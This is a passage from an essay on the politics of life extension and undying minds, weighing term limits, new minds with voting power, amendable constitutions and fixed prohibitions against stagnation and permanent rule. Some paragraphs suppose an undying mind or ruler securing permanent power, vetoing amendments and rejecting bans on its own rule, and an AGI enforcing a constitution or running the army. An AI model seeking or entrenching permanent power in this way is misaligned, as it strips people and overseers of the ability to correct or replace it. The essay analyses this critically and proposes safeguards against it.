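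Davis gives a qualified defence of life extension in *New Methuselahs* (2018). In his World Economic Forum article, *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018), he lists long-lived dictators and an overly conservative society among the possible harms. He replies that a harm must be serious enough to outweigh people's liberty, and that nobody bans expensive medicine just because it makes death slightly worse for those who can't afford it. The medicine example shows that some harms are too small to justify a ban, but not that stagnation is one of them, and he doesn't estimate in the article how bad stagnation would be.

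In *New Methuselahs*, Davis is more hopeful about the people themselves, and expects longer lives to produce a wiser, less violent and more responsible society. Agar advises caution in a review of the book, recalling how plausible the worldwide spread of liberal democracy seemed just after European communism collapsed. Santa Clara University's *Radical life extension* calls longer healthy lives very good, but lists the risk of stasis among seven ethical difficulties.

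To prevent overcrowding, Davis would rather limit births than ban life extension, but limiting births could make stagnation worse. If an undying population grew by only 0.2% a year, people born in the next 60 years would make up just 11% of it by the end of that period. Looser limits would allow a larger share of newcomers, at least for a while. Bailey cites the demographer Jay Olshansky's estimate that if everybody had become immortal at once and fertility had followed its expected course, the population would reach about 13 billion in 2100. About half of those people would have been born since the debate.

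About 25 years after his book, Fukuyama still told Walker, in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that without generational turnover "you'd never have social change". That is too strong, since American cohorts became far more tolerant of same-sex relationships without being replaced. Fukuyama also cited Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco, who he thought had lived long past the proper end of their political lives. Franco's death opened the way to democracy in Spain, but Castro had handed power to his brother years before he died, and Cuba remained a one-party state.

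Walker suggested that longer lives might still be better once all their effects are considered. Fukuyama answered that the knowledge people accumulate becomes rigid and out of touch. He added that he wonders how many of his own attitudes merely reflect the period he was born in, though his ability to question them is slight evidence against his claim about rigidity.

*Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example* objects that life extension is not a perfect example of a negative externality, because such an example should be easy to explain and hard to dispute. Part of the difficulty is that death has several effects at once. It vacates an office, removes a voter, breaks up a fortune and silences someone others were afraid to contradict. *Against immortality?* mentions that the death of even a much-loved elderly relative can be freeing for a family. A society without death could try to achieve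 each of these effects by other means.

### Limited terms

If the trustee had to leave office after 20 years, it would keep its life, its memories and its friends. Its clerks could speak more freely, knowing that somebody else would soon decide their promotions. The charity would lose an experienced trustee every 20 years, though it could still ask the former trustee for advice.

A term limit designed for mortals would not be enough. If ten undying minds took turns of 20 years, each would return to office after 180 years, and the ten could share power for ever. Allowing one term per lifetime would prevent this, but every office would then need five new minds a century. The rule would also have to count all copies of a mind as the same person, or a ruler could be succeeded by a copy. And a former ruler who was owed favours built up over three centuries might keep control from outside office.

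A mind that lives for ever has good reason to accept term limits before anyone holds permanent power. Suppose ten equally strong minds could fight for it. Each would have a one-in-ten chance of ruling for ever and a nine-in-ten chance of living for ever under another's rule. Taking turns gives each the same expected time in power without the risk of permanent subjection. Once one of them has won, this reason disappears. China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, when Xi Jinping was already in office. A secure ruler would have reason to step down only if it feared drift in its own values more than it feared its successors' values.

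### New minds with a real share of power

Term limits change who holds office, but they don't bring new people into the pool of candidates. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may require new beings who learn from scratch, without anyone pushing them too hard toward particular moral views. A mind that began learning in 1850, from the testimony of freed slaves as well as their owners, would not have to unlearn what the trustee absorbed in 1700.

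These newcomers would need enough power to matter, even though each new group would be a smaller share of an undying population. One way to offset their shrinking share is to reduce the weight of each mind's vote by a sixtieth every year, which is about the rate at which death now removes adults. A vote would lose half its weight in about 41 years, and the trustee's would now be worth less than 1% of a newcomer's. This would reproduce one effect of death, but old minds would have almost no say in laws that affected them, so they would need rights that no majority could take away.

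Newcomers may also have worse values than the minds they outvote. Nazi students took control of Germany's national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power. New minds bring variety, but a society would still need some way to resist the bad values among them.

An undying ruler would usually prefer newcomers who agreed with it, and whoever chooses what they learn from can make agreement likely. A ruler that seriously doubted its own values might want independent newcomers. If a saved copy still approves of lending to slave traders, the trustee learns very little, because the copy began with the same opinions. Agreement from minds trained by strangers would be better evidence. The trustee would therefore have to let people it didn't control do the training, which a ruler interested only in keeping power would never allow.

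### Rules that people can amend

A constitution can outlast its authors without locking in everything they believed, if later generations can amend it. This preserves order and lets a society correct mistakes without a revolution. Amendment has to be hard enough that a temporary majority can't make itself permanent, but easy enough to remove old mistakes.

In the example of the reform and the three cohorts, support reached 65% with ordinary deaths and births, but only 57% when births continued and nobody died. If adopting the reform had required 60% support, only the society with ordinary deaths could have done so. A society that abolished death and kept its old constitution would therefore make that constitution harder to change.

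Laws could instead expire unless people voted to renew them, so that the defenders of an old rule would need the majority. Thomas Jefferson proposed something like this to James Madison in 1789. He used mortality tables to work out that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no law should bind people for longer than that. Among people who never died, his calculation would give no expiry date, so they would have to choose one on some other basis.

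Interpretation matters as much as amendment. MacAskill describes an AGI that enforces a constitution, with the AGI's original version kept in storage to check that later versions still interpret the constitution faithfully. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools under an amendment that Congress had proposed in 1866. Congress was funding segregated schools in Washington at the time, so if the judges had been able to ask the amendment's drafters, they might well have got a different answer. An AGI that always consulted a law's drafters would prevent this kind of reinterpretation, which has often improved laws.

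A ruler would readily accept an amendment procedure it could veto, but such a procedure would not substitute for turnover. Somebody else would have to enforce a procedure that could remove the ruler's powers. If AGIs ran the army and cared about the procedure rather than the person in office, the ruler might have to obey the result.

### A few fixed prohibitions

The most modest approach is to fix a few prohibitions permanently and leave everything else open. Finnveden and his colleagues think many groups with different values would agree to ban weapons capable of destroying civilisation, and might also agree to ban the permanent lock-in of bad, inflexible values. These bans would preserve a society's chance to correct its other mistakes.

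But the people who choose the prohibitions may choose badly. John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689 but excluded atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. If the most tolerant people of the trustee's time had written a short list of permanent bans, it might well have included atheism. This is a reason to ban only acts that later people could not undo, such as destroying a civilisation, and not opinions.

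Enforcement brings back Hanson's worry, since somebody would need the power to inspect every laboratory that might build such a weapon. MacAskill himself warns that a world's commitment to only minimal moral norms could lead to a much more thorough lock-in. The enforcers might decide that certain ideas made people likely to build weapons, and then ban those ideas.

An undying mind should find most of these prohibitions easy to accept, because it has more to lose from a catastrophe than any human. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone, a mind that can't die in any other way will live another 1,000 years on average. Cutting the risk to 0.01% adds 9,000 years. For a person with 40 years left, the same cut adds less than nine months.

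A ban on permanent rule is different, because it would protect everyone except the ruler. A mind that had already secured its position would have no selfish reason to accept the ban, and might sincerely believe the world was safer under its rule. Its rivals would have to impose the ban while they were still strong enough to enforce it, which in MacAskill's example might mean within the first ten years.
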